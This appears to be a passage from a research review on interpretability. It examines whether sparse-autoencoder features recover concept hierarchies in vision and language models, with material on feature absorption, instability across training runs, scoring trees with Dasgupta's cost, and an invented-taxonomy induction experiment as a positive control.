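A poor score against WordNet is as hard to interpret as a good one. A model could arrange its concepts exactly as WordNet does and still score poorly because the dictionary dropped some links, the rule for finding links missed others, or WordNet's own levels are uneven. Researchers need to rule out these explanations before they conclude that a model organizes concepts differently from people.

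### How absorption removes a correct link

Suppose a model represents every corgi as the dog direction plus a direction for what makes it a corgi, so the model contains the human hierarchy. A researcher has 1,000 photographs of dogs and features for three breeds, each of which fires on every photograph of its breed and on nothing else. The researcher links a parent feature to a child feature if the parent fires on at least 90% of the photographs on which the child fires.

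The table compares two dictionaries trained on the same activations. In one, the dog feature fires on every dog. In the other, the corgi feature has absorbed the dog direction, so the dog feature doesn't fire on most photographs of corgis.

| Breed | Photographs | Dog feature fires, tidy dictionary | Dog feature fires, with absorption | Link from dog, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | 200 | 200 | 40 (20%) | Lost |
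| Poodle | 300 | 300 | 294 (98%) | Kept |
| Beagle | 500 | 500 | 500 (100%) | Kept |

With absorption, the dog feature still fires on 834 of the 1,000 dogs. If it fires on nothing else, its F1 for "dog" is 0.91, so a check of individual features would find little wrong, even though the link from dog to corgi is lost.

Suppose both dictionaries also have an animal feature that fires on all 1,000 photographs. The rule then links animal directly to corgi. In the tidy dictionary, the researcher deletes this link as redundant because animal already connects to corgi through dog. With absorption, the link from dog to corgi is missing, so the direct link stays and the graph shows corgis beside dogs as a separate kind of animal. Someone reading the graph might conclude that the model doesn't treat corgis as dogs, although the model's activations are the same for both dictionaries.

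Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. The kind of error depended on the dictionary's sparsity. When few features were active at a time, a feature for a word's first letter seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. It missed fewer when many features were active, but fired on more wrong words. A very sparse dictionary will therefore tend to lose true links in the hierarchy, and a less sparse one may gain false ones.

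### A good reconstruction and an empty graph

The matching pursuit dictionary shows how much the hierarchy depends on the rule for finding links. Of the dictionaries that Grandien and colleagues compared, it reconstructed the representations of all three models best. It left 14% of the variance unexplained for DINOv2 and 15% for Gemma-4 E2B, while the next-best dictionaries left 20% and 18%. But linking its features by co-activation produced an empty graph for CLIP and at most a single parent with its children for Gemma.

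The mismatch may come from how the encoder picks features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proves that once the encoder has picked a feature, what remains of the input is at right angles to that feature's direction. Suppose u is the dog direction and v the corgi-specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has one feature for u and another for the whole corgi, u + v, rescaled to length 1. On a corgi, the dog feature's match is 1 and the corgi feature's is √2, or about 1.41. The encoder therefore picks the corgi feature and subtracts its contribution. Nothing remains, so the dog feature never fires on a corgi. A researcher who looked only at co-activation would find no relation between the two features, even though the corgi feature's direction contains the dog direction.

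If the dictionary had learned u and v separately, both features would fire on a corgi and the link would appear in a co-activation graph. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that, in tests on artificial vectors generated from a known tree, only matching pursuit preserved both the similarities within each level and the separation between levels. So matching pursuit can represent a tree, but a co-activation graph may not show the links.

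CLIP's dictionary may still lack a good hierarchy, since almost all the links that Grandien and colleagues found with a different rule were in the wrong order. The empty graph is therefore weak evidence for or against one.

Sparse dictionaries may also miss structure that isn't made of directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites work by Csordas and colleagues on a small network that learned to copy sequences. The network stored information in "onion-like" layers that no linear readout can access. If a larger model stored a hierarchy this way, a dictionary that adds up directions would probably miss it.

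### Different sizes, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how a dictionary's size changes its features. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can learn nine, one for each combination, so only one fires on a blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser, so training favours it, although it contains no new information.

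Neither dictionary has a hierarchy. In the small one, "blue" and "square" are independent, and in the large one, which has features such as "blue square", no two features ever fire together. Parents and children, such as "blue" above "blue square", would appear only in a dictionary that had both sets of features, even though the network would be the same.

To test real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. Some features improved it, which showed that the smaller dictionary lacked some information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 small had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Other features made reconstruction worse because they repeated information that the smaller dictionary already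 had. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size yields a complete list of indivisible features. They advise choosing the size to suit the task, which is sensible for many purposes but leaves no natural dictionary size at which to compute a taxonomy score.

### Different starting points, different features

Even dictionaries of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For Pythia-160m, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, and for Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Across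 nine dictionaries trained for Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words. A taxonomy built from the first dictionary could have a category for legal citations that a taxonomy built from the second lacked, though neither dictionary would describe the model better.

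Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were near this average, since many reappeared in almost all of the dictionaries and a smaller group in almost none. The overall rate is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the results are compatible because Paulo and Belrose studied other models and found that larger dictionaries share fewer features.

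Stable features also matter more than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off sets of each, using four times as many unstable features because these fire less often. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more. The unstable features mostly responded to the form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

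Features that don't reappear can still reflect something stable in the model. Take a three-dimensional region of activation space. One dictionary might cover it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors and can describe every point in the region. But no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so under a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries have no matching features. Gerasimov and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, in which the unstable features as a group occupied similar subspaces in each run. Those subspaces had fewer effective dimensions than the ones stable features occupied.

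In a hierarchy, a parent may therefore recur while its children change from run to run. Grandien and colleagues compared graphs from different random starts, but they reported that the graphs had similar sizes, not that they contained the same links, so we can't tell from their comparison how often this happens. If 42% of features reappear and a link needs both of its ends, only about 18% of links would survive a new start, assuming that the two ends reappear independently. The true share is probably higher, since stable features may tend to be linked to one another, but a single dictionary is still weak evidence that a model lacks a human category or has an unusual one.

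### Familiar things grouped by a word or a shape

Some mismatches look more like real differences between the two hierarchies. CLIP's "pool" family, for example, groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which Grandien and colleagues attribute to the word that links them. In WordNet, a swimming pool is an artifact, a pond is a body of water and billiards is a game, so their lowest common ancestor is at or near the root. Coverage for the "pool" feature would be close to zero, even though the word connects its members.

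CLIP's bird family, which includes angels, is another such mismatch, because WordNet puts angels under spiritual beings, a long way from birds.

The two groupings follow different principles. The "pool" family depends on English happening to use one word for three things. French uses different words (*piscine*, *étang* and *billard*), so if this explanation is right, a version of CLIP trained on French captions shouldn't have the family. The angels are probably grouped with the birds because of their wings and feathers, so they could be there even in a model that had never seen a caption.

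The angel case also depends on the feature's name. Angels are an error or a sign of an unusual taxonomy if a researcher calls the parent "birds", but they belong there if the name is "things with feathered wings". People understand that category at once, even though English has no single common word for it. A grouping that seems unique to the model can therefore be an ordinary human one with the wrong label.

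Both cases are illustrations from one type of dictionary, and neither is strong evidence of a lasting difference between CLIP and people. Showing that CLIP itself relies on the grouping would require testing more dictionaries and intervening on the "pool" direction.

### Themes, parts and text formats

A model may also use a relation other than "is a kind of". Grandien and colleagues deliberately define hierarchies broadly enough to allow this, and one of their examples puts a tennis racket and a tennis serve below tennis. Neither is a kind of tennis, but an image showing either one has to do with tennis, which is all that the co-activation rule tests. People also group things this way, for example when they arrange a shop by sport, so such a hierarchy would differ from WordNet in the relation it uses but could still match human thinking.

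Leask and colleagues found similar mixtures inside individual features. They trained a second sparse dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, which expressed each of the 49,152 original features as a combination of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. WordNet places Einstein under physicist and scientist, so a comparison with it would count most of these elements as errors. The feature for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

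The basic elements in these combinations help identify a feature. A language model given descriptions of them picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so each feature's list of elements leaves out a good deal. The experiment also examined only the dictionary's directions, so it doesn't show that the model uses "starts with E" when it processes Einstein's name.

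Other groupings follow the format of a text. Leask and colleagues recount that Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, for digits, and for base64 that encodes ordinary text characters. WordNet has no counterpart to this hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with capital L and lower-case l. Paulo and Belrose found a feature in only one of two dictionaries that fired on "the" and other common words, but only in legal and formal writing.

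A language model has good reason to track what kind of document it is reading, because that affects which word is likely to come next. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that features for the surface form of text were the least likely to reappear across training runs, so an unusual hierarchy of letters and punctuation is more likely than most to be a product of one run.

### The same items with different levels

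Two hierarchies can agree on every item and every small group and still differ in between. Take whale and seal (sea mammals), dog and horse (land mammals), puffin and albatross (seabirds), and robin and owl (land birds). One hierarchy could divide animals by kind and then by habitat, and the other by habitat and then by kind:

- **By kind first:** mammals contain sea mammals and land mammals, and birds contain seabirds and land birds.
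- **By habitat first:** sea animals contain sea mammals and seabirds, and land animals contain land mammals and land birds.

Each hierarchy has 14 parent-child links, and they share only the eight at the bottom. If the hierarchy by kind is the reference, the one by habitat has an edge F1 of 8/14, or 0.57. Each hierarchy has 34 ancestor pairs, and they share 20, so the ancestor F1 is 0.59. A researcher who saw only these scores might think the model had got nearly half of the hierarchy wrong, even though its hierarchy differs from the reference only in which division comes first.

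Nava and Wyart's account of word counts suggests how a language model might make this choice. In their theory, the division with more support from co-occurrence is stronger. For these eight animals, the division by habitat is stronger exactly when words such as "seal" and "puffin" occur together more often than words such as "seal" and "horse". That seems quite possible in nature writing, though someone would have to test it in a trained model.

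The linear maps of Sakata and colleagues placed the dolphin among the fish in Llama 3.1 8B. The model itself may group them this way, since dolphins live in the sea and people may often mention them alongside fish. The placement may also be an error in the maps.

### Groups that people have no word for

A model could also have a category that people have never named. It would be difficult to recognise, and some evaluation methods would exclude it from the start. Grandien and colleagues' first requirement, for instance, is that every node should correspond to a concept people can understand. That is reasonable for helping people navigate a dictionary, but a hierarchy that met the requirement could not reveal a concept people don't share.

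Dropping the requirement lets in a lot of noise. The meaningless feature that Cao and colleagues found above most others had a direction close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. It therefore probably reflects the overall spread of the data rather than a very general concept with no human name. When Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the feature's supposed children, the classifiers' directions had little in common with it.

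A better candidate for an alien concept is the DINOv2 feature that fired on only seven kinds of bird. WordNet has no synset for this group, but that doesn't make the concept alien, since a bird-watcher might be able to name what the seven have in common.

The most direct evidence about unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. They looked for concepts in its activations and kept those that another network could learn and that did not appear in human games. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and became better at finding the right moves in new positions of the same type.

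So a network can hold concepts that experts don't yet use but can learn. This may not be true of the network's concepts in general, because the researchers had already discarded those that were hard to teach. With only four players, some of the improvement could also have come from practice. The researchers studied each concept separately and didn't check whether one was more general than another, so the experiment doesn't test a hierarchy.

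### Structure that no tree can hold

Some concepts overlap in ways that any tree distorts. For example, three colours and three shapes combine into nine coloured shapes, each with two parents. A blue square is both a blue thing and a square thing. A tree allows each combination only one parent, so it loses nine of the 18 links whether it divides first by colour or by shape. This problem arises mainly with imposed trees and with references that researchers have cut down to a tree.

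A ring is hard to represent as a tree. Leask and colleagues report that Joshua Engels and colleagues found a cluster of features in a GPT-2 dictionary that reconstructs the activations for weekday names as a cycle. In a ring, Tuesday is close to both Monday and Wednesday, which are further from each other. To show this, a tree would need one group with Monday and Tuesday but not Wednesday, and another with Tuesday and Wednesday but not Monday. A tree doesn't allow two groups to overlap unless one contains the other.

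A graph in which features can have several parents could include both groups, but it would need seven pairs of adjacent days to cover the whole week, and it still wouldn't represent the week as a cycle. A taxonomy that lists the seven days as siblings avoids false links by leaving out their order. In either case, a low score would come from fitting a hierarchy to something that isn't one, not from a difference between the model and people, who also think of the week as a cycle.

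Structure of this kind may also contribute to the instability of dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose suggest that dictionaries with different random starts could approximate it with different straight directions. One dictionary might have a feature for Monday to Wednesday and another a feature for Tuesday to Thursday, and neither feature would mark a real boundary.

### Comparing categories with people's

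Researchers have also compared models with human judgments without using a taxonomy such as WordNet. Most of these comparisons test whether the similarity between concepts in a model matches human similarity judgments, not whether the model has the same hierarchy.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three studies from the 1970s, by Eleanor Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For each of more than 40 language models, they sorted the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, which puts each item with the nearest cluster centre. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where random clusters average 0 and a perfect match is 1.

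Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe, two similar early methods, came close to the best results of recent models. This fits the finding that word co-occurrence alone can produce much of WordNet's arrangement.

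Agreement was much weaker within categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, and Shani and colleagues tested whether the models' vectors reflected such ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. A language model's bird category may therefore have roughly the same members as a person's but different best examples.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds two costs:

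L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. If the 1,049 items fell into 34 equal categories, it would be log₂ 34, or about 5.1 bits. The other term, weighted by β, is high when a category contains items with very different vectors. A lower total counts as more efficient, and the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories.

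This result is less surprising than it sounds, because k-means chooses clusters to keep items close to their centres. If the distances for the human categories come from the same model's vectors, as the formula implies, the comparison uses the same measure that k-means minimises. Any grouping from another source would probably look inefficient, so the result is weak evidence that people and models have different aims.

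None of this tests a hierarchy, because the categories are a flat list. A model whose clusters separate birds from furniture gets a perfect score whether it places birds under animals or under furniture.

The usual test for images is the odd-one-out task, in which people look at three pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies it to neural networks by finding the two pictures with the most similar representations and treating the third as the network's choice. The network's score is how often this matches the human choice. The paper also fits a linear transformation of the representations to bring the network's choices closer to people's, and tests it on pictures left out of the fitting. If accuracy improves on those pictures, the network already had the information that people use but gave it too little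 weight, which would be another way for a mismatch to overstate the real difference.

People and networks can also make the same choice for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) describes people's choices and a network's choices using sets of dimensions, some for what an object is and others for how it looks. Removing one dimension at a time showed which mattered for each choice. People and networks often agreed, but in a sizable share of those cases they relied on very different dimensions. People relied more on meaning than the networks did.

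Asked for the odd one out among a lemon, a banana and a fire engine, a person may pick the fire engine because it isn't a fruit, and a network may pick it because it isn't yellow. If the fire engine is replaced with a yellow taxi and the banana with a strawberry, the person will still pick the vehicle, but the network may pick the strawberry. The first set of pictures alone wouldn't reveal that the network groups things by color rather than by kind.

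The odd-one-out task gives some information about hierarchy, because in a tree the two items with the deepest common ancestor belong together. Corgi, poodle and robin test the boundary of "dog", and corgi, robin and taxi test the boundary of "animal". But accuracy is an average over triplets and doesn't show whether the answers fit a single tree. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler, Klaus Greff and colleagues came closer to testing a hierarchy by collecting human judgments at several levels of generality, from broad distinctions to fine ones. They found that vision models do not capture all of these levels as people do, and that training the models on human-like judgments improved the match. But their test still measures similarity at each level, and doesn't establish which concepts a model places above others.

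## How a hierarchy that people do not share could be detected

Scoring against a human taxonomy cannot reveal a hierarchy that people don't share, because any link missing from that taxonomy counts as an error. Research on building taxonomies from text has the same problem. According to *Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (2018), it is unclear how to score concepts and relations that are missing from the reference taxonomy.

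To detect a hierarchy that people do not share, researchers could build one from activations alone and keep only the links that recur across dictionaries. They could then test whether it predicts new data better than human taxonomies do, and whether the model generalises along it. They would use human judgment only at the end, to work out what the categories are. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, often for other purposes, but combining them in this order is a proposal.

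### Keeping the links that recur

A researcher trains several dictionaries on the same model, varying the random initialization, the size and the training method, and infers a hierarchy from the co-activations of each dictionary's features. The researcher then matches features across dictionaries by the similarity of their directions and looks for each link in all the other hierarchies.

Suppose that, out of ten other dictionaries, three lack a counterpart to one of the two linked features, one has both counterparts but no link, and six have the link. The link recurs in 60% of all ten dictionaries, but in 86% of the seven that have both counterparts. Reporting both figures helps readers distinguish dictionaries that lack one of the features from those that have both but don't link them.

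Similar graph statistics cannot replace this count, because they don't show that two graphs contain the same links. Grandien and colleagues trained each type of dictionary from three random starts. For the ordinary dictionary on CLIP, the graphs averaged 2,120 features and 3,011 links, with standard deviations of 42 and 77. They concluded that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process. But if two graphs had the same 2,120 features and the same 225 parents, with 3,011 links placed at random in each, they would share only about 19 links, and their statistics would still look the same.

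Researchers have tested the recurrence of features much more thoroughly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether switching off a feature has the same effect as switching off its counterpart in another dictionary. Of 640 sampled features, 50, 211 or 368 (8% to 58%) passed this test in all four other random starts, depending on the setting. Ranking the features by the similarity of their directions picked out almost the same ones, with at most three differences per dictionary, so comparing directions, which takes less compute, seems adequate for finding counterparts.

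Features can also recur across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the features recovered by dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger size. Their theory offers a possible explanation. A small dictionary could save space by using one feature for "tree beside a sidewalk", but it would then need a second feature to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own. Small dictionaries therefore do better to represent common single concepts, and larger ones add rarer concepts.

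The theory also predicts that a parent lost to feature splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, where recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. A parent that vanishes only at middle sizes may therefore be real, and the recurrence test should allow for that. These results come from vectors for whole texts and from human hierarchies, so they don't show that an unfamiliar parent would also return.

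*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studies a transformer that processes molecules rather than ordinary language. It reports that over 80% of the features in a smaller dictionary had a near-identical counterpart in a larger one at some layers, and 55% to 65% did at others.

Recurrence within one type of dictionary may only reflect that type's biases. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of features in an ordinary TopK dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of training runs. In a dictionary trained with an activation penalty, 81% did, although it explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, against 89%). A link between features is more credible if it appears in both types of dictionary.

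The strongest argument for the recurrence test is a control experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Few of its features recurred, but automatic explanations of them could still score highly. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal features that only look meaningful, which explanation scores can miss.

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, but one run may be enough to discard the least promising features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics of a single dictionary to predict whether a feature will recur across training runs. Given one feature that recurs and one that doesn't, the prediction ranks them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it uses only how often each feature fires. That result is for dictionaries with 64 features active at a time. With 256, almost no features recurred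 however long the training lasted, so a poor choice of sparsity could lead a researcher to discard every feature.

The test can also be too strict. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each dictionary described the plane with different directions. A real category whose members lie in such a region would fail a comparison of directions. Researchers could still detect it by comparing the inputs on which parent features fire, though this is untested for hierarchies.

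### Dasgupta's cost

A tree that recurs may still describe the model poorly, so the next step is to compare it with WordNet, a second human taxonomy and a shuffled tree. *RaTE* (2023) reviews a data-driven approach of this kind, which selects the taxonomy that best fits a body of text. The same idea works with data from a model.

Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, introduced a way to score any tree against a list of pairwise similarities. For each pair of items, multiply their similarity by the number of leaves under their lowest common ancestor, then add up the results:

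cost = Σ sᵢⱼ × (leaves under the lowest common ancestor of i and j), summed over all pairs i < j

A lower cost is better. Similar items should meet under a small node, where their similarity is multiplied by a small number.

Take a whale, a horse, a puffin and a robin, and suppose a model gives these similarities:

| | Horse | Puffin | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Horse | | 0.1 | 0.5 |
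| Puffin | | | 0.4 |

One tree divides the animals by habitat, another by kind. A shuffled tree pairs them arbitrarily, and a flat tree has no groups.

| Tree | Groups | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By habitat | whale and puffin; horse and robin | 2 × 1.1 + 4 × 1.0 | 6.2 |
| By kind | whale and horse; puffin and robin | 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.3 | 6.8 |
| Shuffled | whale and robin; horse and puffin | 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 1.9 | 8.0 |
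| Flat | none | 4 × 2.1 | 8.4 |

The habitat tree fits this model best. WordNet divides animals by kind, so a score against WordNet would rank the habitat tree below a tree that fits the model less well. But people also commonly sort animals by habitat, so the comparison needs a second human taxonomy. If a recovered tree fits the model better than WordNet does but only as well as a habitat taxonomy does, it is a hierarchy that people share.

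*An Improved Cost Function for Hierarchical Cluster Trees* (2018) recounts that if all items are equally similar, every tree that divides in two at each step has the same cost. With four items and similarities of 1, the cost is 20 whether the tree splits them into two pairs or removes one item at a time. The average cost over all shuffles is therefore 20 times the average similarity, or 20 × 0.35 = 7.0 in the example. The habitat tree's cost is 0.8 below this average, and the kind tree's is 0.2 below.

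The formula gives a flat tree a score of 8.4 however its items are arranged, so it penalises WordNet's nodes just for having many children. Comparing each tree with shuffled copies of itself removes this penalty, since a flat tree then shows no gain or loss.

Dasgupta also proved that finding the tree with the lowest cost is computationally intractable in general, but scoring a given tree is easy. Average linkage, a common method for building the recovered tree, repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average similarity. *A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) gives a guarantee for the resulting tree's revenue, which is the number of items times the sum of all similarities, minus the tree's cost. If no similarity is negative, this revenue is at least a third of the best possible. The habitat tree has a revenue of 8.4 − 6.2 = 2.2, and the flat tree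 has a revenue of 0.

Scoring the recovered tree on the same similarities used to build it biases the comparison in its favor. Researchers should build the tree from one half of the inputs and calculate the cost on the other half, or use a different dictionary. The cost also assumes that each item has one place in the tree, so a feature graph in which a concept has several parents requires several trees or a different score.

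A low cost also doesn't show that a tree is the right kind of structure. *Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) identifies a family of cost functions, including Dasgupta's, for which the true tree has the lowest cost if the similarities have a natural tree behind them. But some tree will have the lowest cost even if there is no natural tree. In the example, the habitat tree implies that the whale and the puffin should be equally similar to the horse, since both meet it at the root. Their actual similarities to the horse are 0.4 and 0.1, because the model also represents kind. Checking such triplets would show whether any single tree describes the model well.

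### Predicting mistakes and other held-out data

A tree could predict which classes a classifier confuses, as well as similarities between representations. In *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, Kang and Lin (2021) built trees from a classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each other class. They judged the results surprisingly good for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and also applied the method to classifiers of written languages and music genres.

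A researcher could test a tree against the model's behaviour by using the number of times the model confuses classes i and j as the similarity sᵢⱼ in Dasgupta's formula. A good tree should place classes that the model often confuses near each other. However, an accurate classifier makes few mistakes, so the counts may be too small to tell two good trees apart. Co-activations on new inputs are more plentiful, but they are a weaker test because the recovered tree was built from co-activations.

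Work on taxonomies offers a second score. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies*, measure how close two concepts are in a tree by the depth at which they meet:

Wu–Palmer similarity = 2 × depth of the lowest common ancestor / (depth of one concept + depth of the other)

The root has a depth of 1. In the small taxonomy used earlier, corgi and poodle have a similarity of 2 × 3/(4 + 4) = 0.75, while animal and vehicle have 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5. Path similarity gave both pairs the same value. Wullschleger and colleagues then check whether pairs that are closer in the tree also have descriptions that are more similar according to a separate language model. They measure the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put all pairs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

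In a toy taxonomy, moving one leaf to a wrong parent lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.37, and moving a whole branch lowered it to 0.33. An older measure, which only checks whether siblings resemble one another, didn't change when the branch moved. When between 2% and 32% of the nodes in five real taxonomies were moved, the score fell along with the F1 against the undamaged version, which suggests that the score can detect errors without a reference.

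However, their score is poorly suited to finding an unfamiliar hierarchy because it implicitly relies on a human taxonomy: the descriptions are in English, and the language model learned similarity from human text. Their other score is even less suitable, since it asks a model whether a sentence such as "antipasto is a type of appetizer" follows from the description of antipasto. The correlation could still work if researchers replaced the similarity of descriptions with held-out similarities from the model under study. Both this change and the full comparison of a recovered tree, two human taxonomies and a shuffle are proposals.

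### How far a new fact spreads

A tree can predict similarities without affecting what the model does. One way to test whether it has an effect, without naming any category, is to teach the model a new fact about one item and see which other items it applies the fact to. People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones are much more likely to believe that sparrows have them than that whales do. Psychologists call this category-based property induction, and they use unfamiliar properties so that people have to rely on how the animals are related.

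*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models generalise in this way along an invented taxonomy, a balanced binary tree with eight entities at the bottom. Every entity and property had a made-up name, as in "hodger gruffres branely", so the models could not have been trained on them before.

Each node above the entities had two properties, which every entity below it inherited. Siblings shared six inherited properties, entities with the same grandparent but different parents shared four, and all other pairs shared two. The training text listed only each entity's properties, not its categories.

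One entity also had a probe property, which the text withheld from its sibling, the target. Each of the six entities outside this pair had a control property of its own. If the model had learned the taxonomy, it should find the probe property more likely for the target than the control properties. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with

induction advantage = log p(probe | target) − average of log p(control | target)

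and averaged the result over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which the models had not seen in training. The probe and control properties had the same verb and differed only in an adverb of equal length in tokens, so a shorter or more natural phrase couldn't win for that reason alone.

They continued training existing models with this material added. The models were Pythia, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 passages in each batch contained the invented facts, and the rest came from the model's original training text. The invented facts made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. They then trained the models for another 5,000 steps on only the original text.

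Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B gave the highest probability to facts they had seen, a lower one to the probe property for the untaught sibling, and a much lower one to properties from other categories. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the gap between the sibling and the other categories disappeared, which is good evidence that the shared properties caused the generalisation.

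### Recovering the invented tree

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the tree was also present in the activations by taking each entity's vector from a middle-to-late layer and applying matching affinity clustering, a method from *Improved Hierarchical Clustering on Massive Datasets with Broad Guarantees* (2021). Each round pairs the clusters so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then merges each pair. Eight entities become four clusters, then two, then one.

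After the models were trained on the invented facts, clustering recovered the whole tree for OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it for Pythia 160M. The same procedure on the same models and entities did not recover the tree before that training, so the recovery came from the training. Without this comparison, similar spellings or the geometry of the layer could have explained the result, since a clustering method always returns some tree. There are 315 balanced binary trees with eight labelled leaves, so a random one would have a 1 in 315 chance of being right.

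Sobotka and colleagues chose a method that always returns a balanced binary tree over standard clustering because the invented taxonomy had that shape. Knowing the shape helped the clustering, but nobody would know the right shape for an ordinary model. Each published tree also comes from a single run, although the average similarity between entities rose with the depth of their shared category across three runs.

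The other experiments found limits on how durable and how general the effect is:

| What Sobotka and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Stopped adding the invented facts | Memory of the facts and generalisation both decayed within a few hundred steps |
| Started from a later stage of the model's original training | Generalisation was mostly stronger |
| Used a larger model with the same data | Generalisation was weaker, and the facts were learned faster |
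| Taught a second taxonomy that regrouped the same entities | The old grouping faded, and the new one took hold less well than in a model without the old one |
| Gave the probe and control properties only in the prompt | Models that had learned the taxonomy still generalised along it |
| Gave a conflicting grouping in the prompt | With enough examples, the models followed the prompt |

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts so quickly that grouping the entities helps them less. If so, finding that a fact barely spreads between entities in a large model is weak evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy.

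The invented taxonomy was also small and regular, with no exceptions, and the facts appeared in every batch. In early trials where the facts appeared less often, the models failed to learn even the stated ones. A repeat with Pythia's original batch size, which cut the invented facts to about 0.1% of tokens, produced the same ordering of the three probabilities, but they separated more slowly and less strongly.

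### A positive control for the whole procedure

For detecting unfamiliar hierarchies, the study may be most useful as a positive control, a case where the structure is known to be present and the procedure should find it. The invented taxonomy has no counterpart in WordNet, and nobody outside the experiment shares it. Sobotka and colleagues clustered the activations directly rather than training sparse dictionaries. A next experiment could train several dictionaries on the changed model, infer a hierarchy from each, keep the links that recur and check whether they reproduce the invented tree.

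If the procedure doesn't find the tree, an empty result for an ordinary model would mean very little. The failure could still show where the procedure breaks down. For example, the eight entities might be too rare to get their own features, or absorption might remove a parent feature. The models without shared properties would serve as a negative control, since finding the tree there would mean it was an artifact of the procedure. The models that learned a second taxonomy would test whether the recovered tree changes when the grouping does.

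In this control, the passages for each level listed all eight entities, so counts of which names appear together would not reveal the tree, but counts of which names share properties would. Recovering the tree shows that a procedure can find structure learned from text, but not whether the model reasons with categories or reflects shared contexts.

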